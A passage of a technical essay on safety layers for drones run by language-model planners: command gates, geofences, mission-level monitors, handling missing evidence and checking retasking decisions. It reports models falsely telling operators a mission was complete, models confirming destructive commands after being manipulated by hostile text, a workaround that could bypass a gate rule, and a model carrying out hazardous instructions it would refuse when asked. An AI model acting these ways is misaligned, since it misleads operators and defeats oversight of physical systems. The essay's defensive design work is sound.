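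3. **Danger level.** Flying to a point is routine, so the command needs no confirmation. Cutting the motors or erasing the flight logs would.
4. **Rate.** The planner has sent only a few commands in the last minute. A planner stuck in a loop would reach the limit here.
5. **Bounds.** The height is below the ceiling, which might be 120 metres, and the speed is within the cap.
6. **Geofence.** The target is 2 km north of the launch point and the fence is 3 km north, so the target is inside.
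7. **Preconditions.** The drone has already taken off. If it were still on the ground, the gate would refuse the command and give that as the reason.

If the command passes, the gate forwards it in MAVLink, the message format that both PX4 and ArduPilot use. In DroneServer, an error in the checking code also blocks the command. The checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to a call, which is negligible compared with the second or so a language model takes per turn.

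The order of the checks determines which reason the planner receives for a rejection, but not whether a command gets through, since every command must pass all seven. A command to climb to 5,000 metres above a point outside the fence would fail on height. If the planner then corrected only the height, its next attempt would fail on the fence. A gate that returned both reasons together would save the planner a turn.

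A tool's danger level has to cover all of its modes. At first, one mode of DroneServer's emergency stop cut the motors without requiring confirmation. Ramos Silva and Burke added a confirmation check after GPT-5.2 used that mode in one simulated trial, with the aircraft on the ground.

Like the switch, the geofence check should use the drone's measured position, not the planner's estimate. Suppose the planner's estimate is wrong and it keeps issuing the command "fly 400 metres north", starting from sector A. The first two moves take the drone to 2.4 and then 2.8 km from the launch point. The third would end at 3.2 km, so the gate rejects it.

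Even with the right position, the gate checks only where a command leads. It cannot stop a drone that a gust is pushing towards the fence, so the verified switch has to stay underneath. The gate and the switch should also use consistent margins, or the gate could accept a waypoint so close to the fence that the switch intervenes every time the drone arrives.

### Ways around the gate

A gate has no effect on commands that bypass it. Ramos Silva and Burke note that another program able to send MAVLink messages could command the aircraft without going through DroneServer. Engineers therefore have to set up the network so that only the gate and the human operator's controls can reach the autopilot.

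*ROSClaw* (2026) describes a similar gate for robots that use ROS 2, a common software framework for robotics. The gate limits speed and lets the model use only the interfaces on an allowlist. Without the allowlist, the model could bypass a speed limit on one type of command by sending the same motion through another. The gate records each blocked attempt and returns a structured reason so that the model can replan. A separate emergency stop works whatever the model does.

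The allowlist also covers changes to the robot's settings. This is especially important for drones because the autopilot stores its own safety limits as settings. In PX4, setting the maximum distance from home to zero turns off that part of the geofence. DroneServer has a tool that writes autopilot settings, and one of the test missions required models to use it. The surveillance drone's planner has no reason to change any setting in flight, so its gate could refuse all such commands.

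A shorter list of tools also gives engineers less to check. In the scored trials, models never called 39 of DroneServer's 98 tools. The surveillance drone might need about ten.

### How the gate performed at the fence

In the main part of Ramos Silva and Burke's study, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each flew eight missions five times on a simulated ArduPilot drone and five times on a simulated PX4 drone, producing 863 scored trials. Another 174 trials covered additional models, longer missions and 27 flights with real drones, bringing the total to 1,037. The researchers scored each trial from flight records that the model could not alter.

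In one mission, the model was ordered to fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the geofence. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence in all 110 trials. The models declined the order without sending a command in 48 trials, and in the other 62 they sent the command and the gate rejected it.

The researchers also tried an out-of-zone mission with MAVLinkMCP, the older project from which they developed DroneServer. MAVLinkMCP has no geofence, and the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials. This shows that some models will fly out of the zone if nothing stops them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fence, because the two programs differ in other ways too.

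The 62 refusals are good evidence that the gate works on obvious cases like a target 50 km away, but repeating the mission tests almost the same thing each time. Targets just beyond the boundary are a harder test. The researchers tried one on a real drone, using a script to order it to a point 30 metres outside the fence. The gate refused the order, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. DroneServer's fence is two-dimensional, with a separate height limit.

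Better models may not make the gate unnecessary, even though the models declined almost half of the orders themselves. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm and gave it household instructions with an obvious hazard, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted all 15 and completed four. When Grover showed it the same camera images and asked beforehand whether it would carry out each instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15, and it objected to none of 15 harmless ones. Asking first is worthwhile, but the answer still comes from the model that the gate is supposed to check.

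A gate can also catch mistakes in the request itself. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested this with a simulated crew of air and ground robots and eight deliberately faulty missions. When a language model directed the crew without enforcement, all eight faulty steps were sent and six made a robot move. One rover kept driving towards a destination outside the permitted area until the mission timed out after 300 seconds. Every planner in the comparison had copied the out-of-bounds destinations correctly from the request, so a more accurate planner would not have helped.

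Bounds and fences cover only the hazards engineers entered in advance. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 flew a small drone into an office wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The model had built an inaccurate map from video, and the errors compounded when it used the map to locate the drone and plan a route. A gate with a height limit and a fence around the building would have accepted every command, so preventing the collision would have required a monitor with its own sensors.

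### What happens after a refusal

Ramos Silva and Burke looked at 27 routine trials from their main campaign in which the gate had refused at least one command. The model still completed the mission in 22 of them (10 of 12 on ArduPilot and 12 of 15 on PX4). The sample is small, but it suggests that models usually cope well with an explicit error message.

One model controlling a real drone found the drone already armed, meaning that the motors were ready to run, and the takeoff command failed. The model then checked the flight mode and climbed using the command for a relative move. This workaround was useful, but if the gate had refused the takeoff for a safety reason, the same approach would have bypassed the rule. A safety rule therefore has to cover every tool that can produce the effect it restricts, such as leaving the ground.

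*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes another way to handle refusals. Its language model writes the whole mission in one pass, as a list of tool calls, and an ordinary program carries out the calls in order. A safety layer checks every movement command before it reaches PX4. If the requested height is outside the permitted band, the layer clamps it to the nearest permitted height. If the target is outside the geofence, the layer aborts the call and reports the failure. The language model can then write a new plan from the drone's current state, but only a limited number of times.

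Clamping keeps the mission going, but it can undermine the mission without producing an error. Suppose the surveillance drone's planner chooses a height of 150 metres so that the camera, pointing straight down, can cover a whole clearing. If the gate reduces this to 120 metres, the camera covers only 64 percent of the area. Clamping the speed from 15 metres per second to 10 adds over two minutes in total to the flights to and from sector A, which uses up nearly all the spare time in the mission. A gate that clamps a value should report the new value to the planner and the operator, and it should refuse the command if the change is large.

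It is hard to judge how well PEACE's approach works, because Uysal and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and report typical behavior without success rates. They wrote 108 test instructions, eight of which asked for safety violations, and ran the system in PX4 simulations. Instructions with explicit distances and heights produced the most reliable plans. In missions with several steps, an undetected failure in one step could spoil later ones. The system writes the whole plan in advance and replans only after a tool call fails, so it works poorly when the scene changes. If a truck drives away after the planner has chosen a viewpoint, the drone will still fly there successfully, and the system won't replan.

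### "Accepted" does not mean "arrived"

The gate could not detect whether a mission had succeeded, and the models' own assessments were unreliable. In 62 of the 124 failed trials, the model output a message to the operator that the mission was complete. Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts and traced these false reports to three sources.

| Basis for the false report | Trials | What would help |
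|---|---|---|
| The server gave a false status | 5 | Fixing the server |
| The server gave a true message that sounded like completion | 23 | Separate messages for "accepted" and "arrived" |
| Nothing from the server supported the claim | 34 | Taking the mission's status from flight records |

Most of the true but misleading messages came from movement tools that returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted a command. MAVLink's *Command Protocol* explains that "accepted" means only that the command is valid and that the autopilot will attempt it. For most commands, the autopilot sends no further message on completion. A language model can easily read "success" after "fly to sector A" as a report that the drone is in sector A.

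This misunderstanding also contributed to the largest group of failed trials, 20 in all, in which the model sent its next command too early. Commands sent too early can be dangerous. In tests with a December 2025 version of DroneServer, a model that had to make a drone take off, fly somewhere and land would send all the commands at once, and the drone landed before reaching its destination. In another case, the model sent a simulated drone towards its destination before it had finished climbing, and the drone hit an obstacle even though each command was acceptable on its own.

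A gate can prevent this by tracking the drone's progress. After accepting "fly to sector A", it can report "on the way" until the measured position is within, say, 10 metres of the target, and then report "arrived". Until then it can refuse "start the watch" because a precondition is not met. It should always let through an order to stop or return home, since the operator may need one at any moment.

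The status should come from the component that has the relevant information, and someone still has to check that component. A defect in DroneServer caused 13 of the failed PX4 trials: it accepted a plan, reported that the mission had started and then did not fly it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of the 13. A bug report on the PX4 forum, *PX4 command ACK and mission-completion mismatches in MAVLink handling*, describes a similar problem in the autopilot, which moved past a mission step that operates a gripper although no gripper had responded. For the surveillance drone, the best evidence that it has watched sector A is twenty minutes of stored images with matching positions.

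Most of the published pass rates leave out how long the drone held its position in the simplest mission, so they hardly reflect the models' poor timing. Without that requirement, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 percent of the routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. With the requirement included, only one model reached 90 percent on ArduPilot and three on PX4. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend adding a timestamp to every status message and giving the model a tool that waits for a set time.

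Storing the whole mission below the planner is safer still. In one simulation, a script with no language model uploaded a survey to DroneServer and disconnected for four minutes. The drone completed all 19 steps in a flight of nearly 38 minutes. In another, the researchers shut down the controlling program midway through the survey, and the drone still completed 27 of 28 steps. When language models supervised a long mission themselves, only three of nine trials passed.

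### Confirmation outside the planner's reach

DroneServer sends its confirmation requests for destructive commands through the language model. Models manipulated by hostile text confirmed the commands themselves, so the requests did not stop them. The height limit and the geofence, which do not depend on the model's cooperation, held in every trial. A person should therefore confirm destructive commands through a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a physical button. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend this but have not built it.

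Two standards for software agents already include a similar safeguard. The Model Context Protocol lets a server send the user to a separate web page for sensitive steps that must not pass through the program running the model. The Agent Client Protocol requires that program to open the page where the language model cannot inspect it or what the user enters. A drone's gate could use such a page to ask the operator to approve a command. If the operator agreed, the gate itself would release the command.

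The gate also has to generate the text of the question. If the planner writes it, any error in the planner's interpretation will also appear in the description, and the operator may approve something other than what the drone is about to do. The gate can instead show the actual command and mark its target on a map. For entry into zone R, the page could show the boundary, the planned route and when authorization expires.

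Stopping the drone should not depend on the planner either. DroneServer lets the model request an emergency stop, but this takes at least one turn, and cutting the motors takes two because it requires confirmation. On the real drones, a safety pilot had a radio switch that acted directly on the autopilot. Cutting the motors makes a multirotor fall, so operators also need a direct command to hover or land.

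### Limits of the evidence

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote and ran all their own tests, including 29 attack and misuse cases in which the gate behaved as they had specified. They have not formally verified any part of the gate. AI coding tools wrote the software under their direction, and they fixed the defects that a separate automated review found. This doesn't make the gate unsafe, but it is the component everyone has to trust, so independent testing should come before wider use.

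The real flights show little more than that the same gate works with physical aircraft. The 27 scored flights, 25 of which passed, took place in a netted cage about 6 metres across, with a speed limit of 2 metres per second and a ceiling of 3 metres. Neither PX4 nor ArduPilot was certified in any of these studies. The NASA paper *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes the reliability of open-source avionics as "not easily assured".

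The pass rates are probably too high. After some of the flights, the researchers relaxed several scoring rules and limits and fixed defects in their server. They then repeated failed or interrupted trials but did not replace any passes, so the repeats could raise the pass rates but not lower them. Of 49 PX4 trials that had failed before one fix, 22 passed on the second attempt. Some of those would probably have passed without the fix, because results vary from run to run. When the researchers repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, three failed. These changes matter less for the geofence result, which is based on recorded commands and positions.

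The researchers also flew the missions with an ordinary script that called the same tools. It passed all eight of its missions on ArduPilot and, after they fixed the server, all 40 runs on PX4. It was faster than the models, and its timing was exact. If the surveillance drone only had to watch sector A for twenty minutes, a script would be the better choice.

A language model is more useful when nobody knows the task's details in advance. In one mission, the models had to find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return, and they succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. But Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous orders or a change of plan during a flight. Handling these is the main reason to put a language model on the surveillance drone, and a gate that checks heights and boundaries cannot detect whether the model has understood them.

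## Checking whether the mission can still succeed

The surveillance drone can stay inside the fence, pass every check at the gate and obey every written rule, and still run out of time for its task. Language-model planners are prone to such errors. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) warns that a model may ignore a battery limit or produce a coherent-sounding plan that no drone could carry out.

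Autopilots do little to catch this. PX4 runs "mission feasibility checks" on an uploaded mission, but its *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* page describes them as basic sanity checks. They mainly check for conflicts with the geofence and for missing takeoff or landing steps. PX4 also has an option that lets a drone rejoin its route partway along, so a drone that took off beside a later leg can skip most of the mission while flying normally. If an operator pauses and resumes a photo survey, the rest of the interrupted leg gets no images. PX4 advises operators to keep the option off for camera surveys.

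### Joint admissibility

To catch such failures, a monitor has to track the progress of the mission as well as the state of the vehicle. Tsai and Hariri write *x* for the vehicle's state and *z* for mission progress, such as the checkpoints reached and the fuel left. *S*ₚ is the set of states that are safe for the vehicle, and *S*ₘ is the set of combined states from which the mission can still succeed. Their rule that the car must stay safe and the mission achievable at every predicted step then becomes

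*x*ₖ ∈ *S*ₚ and (*x*ₖ, *z*ₖ) ∈ *S*ₘ for every *k* from 1 to *H*

A command that meets both conditions is jointly admissible. A fallback action replaces any command that does not. The prediction horizon, *H*, is the number of steps predicted.

*S*ₘ plays the same role for the mission as the recoverable states do for the fence, so the induction argument could in principle protect the mission too. But the backup would have to keep the mission achievable, and one that only brakes and hovers usually can't.

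### A fuel budget for the surveillance drone

Suppose the planner orders a look at sector B five minutes into the watch. The trip there and back takes 377 seconds, 223 more than the 154 the drone can spare in the whole mission. The battery failsafe would not trigger, because PX4 compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, and at sector B the drone would have several times the flight time it needs. The drone would return to sector A, resume the watch and leave when its battery required it to, having watched for just over sixteen of the twenty minutes.

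A mission-level monitor would reject the trip, but how soon depends on how far ahead it predicts. Each second the drone flies towards sector B adds a second to the return flight, so the spare time shrinks by two seconds per second and runs out after 77 seconds. Suppose the monitor rejects the trip as soon as it predicts that no spare time will be left, and the backup then flies the drone straight back to sector A.

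| How far ahead the monitor looks | When it rejects the trip | Spare time once back at sector A |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of the trip | Before the drone leaves | 154 s |
| 60 seconds | 17 seconds into the flight | 120 s |
| 10 seconds | 67 seconds into the flight | 20 s |
| Not at all | 77 seconds into the flight | 0 s |

If the planner repeated the order in any of these cases, the monitor would reject it at once, so no more time would be wasted. A mission-level monitor can therefore limit the time lost to accumulated planner errors, if its backup resumes the watch. If the backup instead hovered on the way to sector B, the mission would fail immediately in the last case and a little later in the others.

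The forecast also depends on the wind. A detour to look at a road 1 km east of sector A would take 133 seconds there and back, which the drone can just manage in still air. If a headwind then slowed the flight home from 15 to 12 metres per second, the drone would be about 13 seconds short. A monitor that always assumes the headwind will falsely reject this detour on calm days, while one that assumes still air will sometimes allow a detour that cuts the drone's watch short.

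Engineers can avoid choosing a fixed horizon by requiring every plan to include a way to finish. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) does this for any resource that a vehicle uses up and can renew at certain places. Its filter checks plans that follow the planner's route for different lengths of time and then take a backup path to a renewal place, such as a charging station. A plan is valid if it is safe and stays within the budget, and the filter commits to the valid plan that follows the planner's route longest. If no plan is valid, the vehicle keeps to its previous one, as in Black-Box Simplex. By the same induction, the vehicle never exceeds its budget, provided it starts with a valid plan and the model of resource use is correct.

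That guarantee covers reaching the charger but not watching sector A. To protect the mission, engineers could define the backup path as "return to sector A, finish the watch, fly home". The filter would then accept a detour only if the drone could still complete the whole mission afterwards.

### Faulty commands in simulated driving

Tsai and Hariri tested their monitor in a highway simulator by inserting faults into otherwise normal mission commands. Some faults made the car approach a checkpoint late or bypass it, some sent it towards or through a restricted region, and some delayed it until it could no longer finish within its budget. They ran each method on 108 drives, varying the traffic, timing and checkpoint layout.

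| Method | Missions completed | Mission-fault detection rate | Restricted-region violation rate | Fallback actions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission check, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle and mission check, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The margins of error on the completion rates are about nine percentage points, so the improvement from 44 to 73 percent is clear. Simplex scores zero because its design gives it no information about checkpoints or budgets. More surprisingly, the monitor in the third row, which examined only the current state, detected 41 percent of the mission faults and intervened about 30 times per drive, yet the car completed no more missions than with no monitor. By the time such a monitor detects that a mission has become infeasible,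 it is often too late to recover.

Tsai and Hariri also varied the horizon, and they measured false rejections separately on drives without faults.

| Steps predicted | Missions completed, with faults | Fallback actions per drive, with faults | Acceptable commands rejected, without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
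| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

Looking four steps ahead was clearly better than looking one or two ahead, and looking further added almost nothing. False rejections rose with the horizon up to six steps, as expected when a monitor acts on less certain predictions. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps as the best compromise, but eight steps did about as well here with fewer false rejections. That drop in false rejections may be chance, because the completion rates in the fault-free test are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six drives per setting.

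Tsai and Hariri then examined 30 drives that failed despite the mission-level monitor. In all 30, the fallback controller had acted but did not prevent the failure. It keeps to the lane and slows down, which does little to help a car that is about to miss a checkpoint. In 24 of the 30, the vehicle also failed the safety requirements, so this fallback did not protect it as a verified backup controller should. In nine, the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. They conclude that better recovery and replanning would help more than better detection.

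For the surveillance drone, the most useful fallback is probably the last task that passed the check. If the monitor rejects the trip to sector B before the drone leaves, the drone should keep watching sector A while the planner tries again.

These tests did not use a language model. The planner followed fixed rules, and the researchers inserted its mistakes. In a smaller test of 36 drives per method, a neural network that had learned highway driving by trial and error gave the commands. The mission-level monitor raised its completion rate from 28 to 75 percent, while the rate with a monitor for vehicle safety alone was 25 percent. This suggests that the mission-level monitor does not depend on one kind of planner. However, all the inserted faults involved checkpoints, restricted regions or the budget, which the monitor checks. A language model could make other kinds of mistakes, so the detection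 rate of 59 percent may not apply to it.

### When permitted actions add up to a prohibited one

With several vehicles, a mission can fail even though each vehicle's record shows no violations. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated surveillance team of three aircraft and a ground vehicle. The team's orders were to watch two sectors, stay out of a closed zone, and not assemble a complete intelligence profile of a facility without approval. A complete profile consisted of the facility's coordinates, images, communications equipment and access routes.

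Each vehicle collected one of the four parts of the prohibited profile, which it was allowed to do, but together the vehicles had the whole profile. The team also exceeded its limit on total radio transmissions, and one aircraft entered the closed zone without authorization from the command node. The monitors on the individual vehicles reported none of these three violations. A mission monitor that received reports from all four vehicles detected all three and identified the vehicles involved.

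The transmission limit shows why stricter checks on each vehicle would not have solved the problem. In one version of the test, each vehicle was allowed to send 500 bytes and the whole team 900, but the team sent 1,200. When two vehicles split this equally, each sent 600 bytes and broke its own limit, but when four did, each sent 300 and passed its check even though the team was still 300 bytes over. Only a monitor that adds up the vehicles' transmissions can detect that the team is over its limit.

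The mission monitor raised no false alarms on a normal mission or in seven legitimate scenarios that resembled violations, such as collecting the same four parts with approval. Language models produced plans that split the work this way, but the main tests replayed a scripted version. Kekatos and colleagues caution that the clean scores come from controlled simulations with known answers and do not measure accuracy in the field.

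### Why missing evidence must give "unknown"

A monitor that combines reports can also miss violations when some reports do not arrive. Kekatos and colleagues repeated the mission once with a single report lost and once with one vehicle jammed, so that its reports stopped. An ordinary central monitor then wrongly reported no violation three times. When the report about the images was lost, for example, the monitor had evidence of only three parts of the profile.

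Their own monitor gave no false all-clears, because its verdict includes both a result ("violation", "no violation" or "unknown") and a record of how complete the evidence is. If the evidence is incomplete, the monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown". It leaves "violation" unchanged, because a missing report cannot undo what other reports have established. All three false all-clears became "unknown".

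A follow-up paper, *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), proves that a monitor in this position needs a third answer besides yes and no. Suppose that a violation consists of four events on four vehicles and that the monitor has received three reports. The fourth event may have happened and its report been jammed, or it may never have happened. The monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so if it must answer yes or no by a deadline, it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. No monitor can therefore always give a definite answer on time and never be wrong. The proof assumes that messages can be delayed without limit and that the evidence comes from at least two vehicles.

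The monitor also needs to detect missing evidence. If each vehicle numbers its reports, a monitor that receives reports 6 and 8 can tell that 7 is missing. Numbering alone would not reveal the loss of a vehicle's last report, so each vehicle also regularly sends a short summary with the highest number it has used. The monitor uses a clock to detect when the summaries stop. In the follow-up's tests, the summary took up 24 of the 364 bytes each vehicle sent per reporting period. Without the summaries, the monitor gave false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks. When the vehicles sent only summaries, it gave no false all-clears, but it never detected a violation either.

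A shorter wait before treating silence as missing evidence also speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. In the earlier simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, a two-second limit wrongly flagged a vehicle as silent about three times per mission. A ten-second limit never did, but it took about nine seconds to detect jamming. A five-second limit gave one wrong flag every two missions and detected jamming in about four seconds.

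Showing that something did not happen takes more evidence than showing that it did. To establish that nobody watched sector A between noon and 12:20, a monitor needs a final report from every vehicle covering those twenty minutes, since any missing report might contain the observation. It also needs a record of which vehicles were still on the team. Without that record, it can't distinguish a vehicle that left the team, leaving its sector unwatched, from one that watched its sector and was then jammed.

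A single drone avoids much of this if its mission monitor is on board, because the evidence about its position, battery and camera does not have to travel by radio. Authorization for zone R still has to arrive by radio, so if the link has failed, the monitor cannot determine whether the commander has withdrawn an earlier authorization. It should then output "unknown", and the drone should stay out of the zone.

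Designers have to choose the response to "unknown" separately for each requirement. If every "unknown" stopped the mission, an opponent could stop it by jamming the radio. The drone can reasonably continue a watch that the commander has already approved but refuse new steps that it could not undo. The system should also tell the operator how old the evidence is. At 12:10, "no violation up to 12:04" is a more useful message than "no violation".

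### Writing down every requirement

A mission monitor can check only requirements that someone has written down and that the vehicle can measure. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes how a NASA project approached this. Engineers wrote requirements, such as staying at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft, in a restricted form of English. Software translated them into temporal logic and then into monitoring code. People still had to decide on the requirements, and every variable in them had to correspond to a signal on the aircraft, so the team planned to start with a full list of the available signals.

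For the surveillance drone, even a short list of requirements relies on signals that are imperfect substitutes.

| Requirement | What the monitor can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watch sector A for twenty minutes | Time in position with the camera pointed at the sector | Fog that hides the road |
| Return with three minutes of battery | Battery gauge and estimated wind | A faulty gauge or a change in the wind |
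| Enter zone R only while authorized | Messages from the commander | A withdrawal that never arrived |

In fog, the monitor could count twenty minutes of observation even if the images showed nothing. Engineers could add an image-quality test, but they would have to define how clear an image must be, and the test could also be wrong.

Requirements also take time to get right. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of work putting monitors into electric aircraft made by the German company Volocopter. The team got the requirements from flight engineers and aviation standards and refined them on recorded flight data. They then tested the monitors in simulation, on the aircraft's own hardware and, for some of them, in test flights. The team kept each specification fixed after the tests on recorded data, because changing it would have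 invalidated those tests.

An order that arrives during a flight can't go through such a process. Dutle and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, since new requirements meant generating new monitors and reinstalling the software before each flight. As a partial solution, they suggested installing common monitors in advance and filling in the values later. As with the zone R rule, engineers could test a monitor for "watch a sector for a set time and return with the reserve" before the flight, leaving only the sector and duration to be filled in.

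## Catching retasking decisions that are permitted but wrong

A mission monitor can protect a mission only if the correct mission is on record, and a planner that misreads a retasking order records the wrong one.

### Two trucks at a depot

Suppose a depot stands in the middle of sector A, where two dirt roads meet. Five minutes into the watch, the commander sends a message: "Stop the watch, spend ten minutes following the truck that left the depot, then come home." The camera shows two white trucks, which the drone's tracking software has numbered 14 and 15. Truck 14 came out of the depot gate and turned east. Truck 15 drove past the gate at about the same time and continued south. Both are moving at 4 metres per second. The planner misreads the video and orders the drone to follow truck 15.

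If engineers have added a tested "follow" action to the drone's library, the planner does not have to substitute another action, and the command passes the earlier checks.

| Check | What it tests | Result for truck 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and safety filter | Can the drone still stop before the fence? | Pass: the truck's route stays well inside |
| Behavior tree | Is this a tested action with allowed values? | Pass: truck 15 exists, and ten minutes is in range |
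| Rule checker | Does the drone enter zone R without authorization? | Pass: zone R is to the west |
| Command gate | Are the height, speed and target within bounds, and is the drone airborne? | Pass |
| Mission monitor | Can the drone follow for ten minutes and get home with its reserve? | Pass, with about nine minutes to spare |

None of these checks has malfunctioned, because the command is safe, well formed, within the rules and feasible. An order to follow truck 14 would pass too, but with only about six minutes to spare, because that truck leads the drone farther from home. A monitor that ranked commands by margin would therefore put the wrong truck first.

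Nothing later in the flight raises an alarm either. The gate correctly reports that the drone is following truck 15, and after ten minutes the tree reports success. By then truck 14 is 2.4 km from the depot. If the trucks look alike, the commander may never discover the mistake.

### Why a better monitor would not help

Suppose a monitor's verdict is a function of the command, the drone's state, the map, the written rules and the mission record. The drone should follow whichever truck came out of the depot, and the planner commands it to follow truck 15. The command is right if truck 15 came out and truck 14 drove past, and wrong if it was the other way round. When the planner issues the command, the trucks are in the same places in both cases, and none of the monitor's inputs records where they came from. The monitor must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, so it either accepts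 the command when it is wrong or rejects it when it is right.

Randomizing the monitor's decision does not solve the problem. A monitor that accepted such commands with probability *p* would accept a wrong command with probability *p* and refuse a correct one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

The argument holds even if engineers prove that the monitor's software computes *f* correctly, run it on a faster computer, or give it a longer forecast. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues used the same reasoning to prove that a monitor with missing reports cannot always give a correct yes or no by a deadline. In their case, an "unknown" verdict solved the problem of false all-clears. The equivalent here is to refer the decision to a person, but the monitor would have to do that on both afternoons. If the planner is right 19 times out of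 20, 19 of every 20 referrals will be about a correct command.

The argument covers only cases that look identical to the monitor. Some wrong retaskings are easy to detect, such as an order to follow a truck that the tracker has never recorded. Engineers can also give the monitor more inputs until the two afternoons no longer look the same, but they need to know where the missing information is. In the two-truck case, it was in the drone's own video, which the planner misread. If both trucks had come out of the depot, the video would not have shown which one the message meant, and only the commander would have known.

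### Where new information can come from

The tracker could supply independent evidence. If it stores each vehicle's path, an ordinary program can test whether the path began inside the depot's boundary. Truck 14's did and truck 15's did not, so the monitor could reject the command without a language model. The test fails if a tree hides the gate, or if the tracker swaps the two trucks' numbers as they pass each other. The test also requires someone to have anticipated that a vehicle's origin would matter.

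The planner's own confidence is a poor substitute. *GURU*, the paper on a hierarchy of learned agents beneath a rules engine, describes a learned model that chose settings for airflow simulations in aircraft design. The model reported 0.90 confidence in a case that then failed, and the physics solver exposed the mistake. A second language model might catch a careless reading of the depot video, but the paper warns that models trained on related data can fail together.

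The commander could also state the intent formally by filling in a short form for each order, with entries such as "a truck", "from the depot" and "after noon". A program could then compare each entry with the tracker's records. Better still, the commander could tap the truck on a screen, which needs no language. Both take more effort than sending a message, so they lose some of the convenience that justified a language-model planner. Having the planner fill in the form would save the effort, but the form would then contain the planner's mistake.

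The commander could also approve a list of tasks before takeoff, such as watching sector A, watching sector B, or following a vehicle out of the depot. OpenGo, a robot system that Ramos Silva and Burke discuss, similarly limits its language model to tested skills. They consider this safer by construction but note that someone has to code every use in advance. An approved list would stop the planner from sending the drone to a sector the commander never had in mind. It would not help the planner choose between tasks on the list, and if the task were to follow a vehicle out of the depot, the planner would still have to pick the vehicle.

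### Cognition Envelopes: checking a decision against a map

*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that researchers at the University of Notre Dame built for drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a mitten or a backpack, a language model decides whether to retask the drone to search around it. The check uses independent evidence to assess that decision.

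The model, GPT-4, describes the photograph, rates the clue's relevance to the missing person, lists areas to search, and then decides whether to send this drone, add the task to a shared queue, or ask an operator. In one example, the missing person is an elderly man who wears glasses, and the drone finds a broken pair on a rock. The model rates the clue as highly relevant and proposes searching two stretches of trail and part of a lake.

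A cognition envelope is a separate program that checks whether a permitted retasking decision is reasonable given the evidence. It differs from a safety envelope, which concerns physical limits, and from asking the model to criticize its own plan. The Notre Dame envelope has two parts. One checks how much time and power a plan would use. The other, which is the main focus of the tests, compares the proposed search area with a map of where the missing person is likely to be.

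To make the map, the program divides the terrain into small cells and calculates for each cell *c*

*p*(*c*) = *R*(*c*) × *A*(*c*)

*R* measures how easily the person could have reached the cell from where they were last seen, given the time elapsed, the slope and obstacles such as rivers. *A* is higher near features that attract lost people, such as trails, roads and shorelines. The program groups the cells into search areas and gives each area a score *q*, based on its average probability per unsearched cell.

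It then calculates two numbers for the area that the model has proposed. The rank *r* runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring area to 1 for the highest. The ratio *ρ* is the area's score divided by the best area's score. The verdict follows a fixed rule:

- **Accept** if *r* and *ρ* both reach their acceptance thresholds.
- **Alert**, which sends the plan to a person, if the plan misses acceptance but *r* or *ρ* reaches a lower threshold.
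- **Reject** otherwise.

Suppose the acceptance thresholds are 0.8 for rank and 0.5 for ratio, and the alert thresholds are 0.6 for rank and 0.3 for ratio. An area with a rank of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.2 is near the top of the list but far less promising than the best area. It fails the acceptance test because its ratio is too low, but its rank passes the alert test, so it goes to a person. A test that used only rank would have accepted the area despite its low ratio.

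All the thresholds also loosen as the map becomes less certain. The program measures this uncertainty with the map's entropy *H*, which is 0 when a single area holds all the probability and 1 when every area is equally likely.

The tests used ten search scenarios in five parts of the United States. Half came from reports of real searches, with invented details where the reports were sparse. The team varied the clue, the weather, the state of the drones and the time since the last sighting (10 to 90 minutes). Some clues lay where a searcher might expect them, others much farther away. The resulting plans received these verdicts:

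| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The paper gives the number of tests as 350 in one place and 360 in another, and the first row adds up to 101 because of rounding. The difference between the rows is still large. The team inspected the results and found that the main obstacles to approval were distance from the last sighting, too little elapsed time, and barriers such as rivers and cliffs, which are sensible reasons to withhold it.

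The map check took about 3 seconds for a region of 1 square kilometre and about a minute for a region of 66 square kilometres. A minute is fast enough when the missing person is on foot, but it may be too slow for a truck, which travels 240 metres in that time at 4 metres per second.

### When the model's reading changes the map

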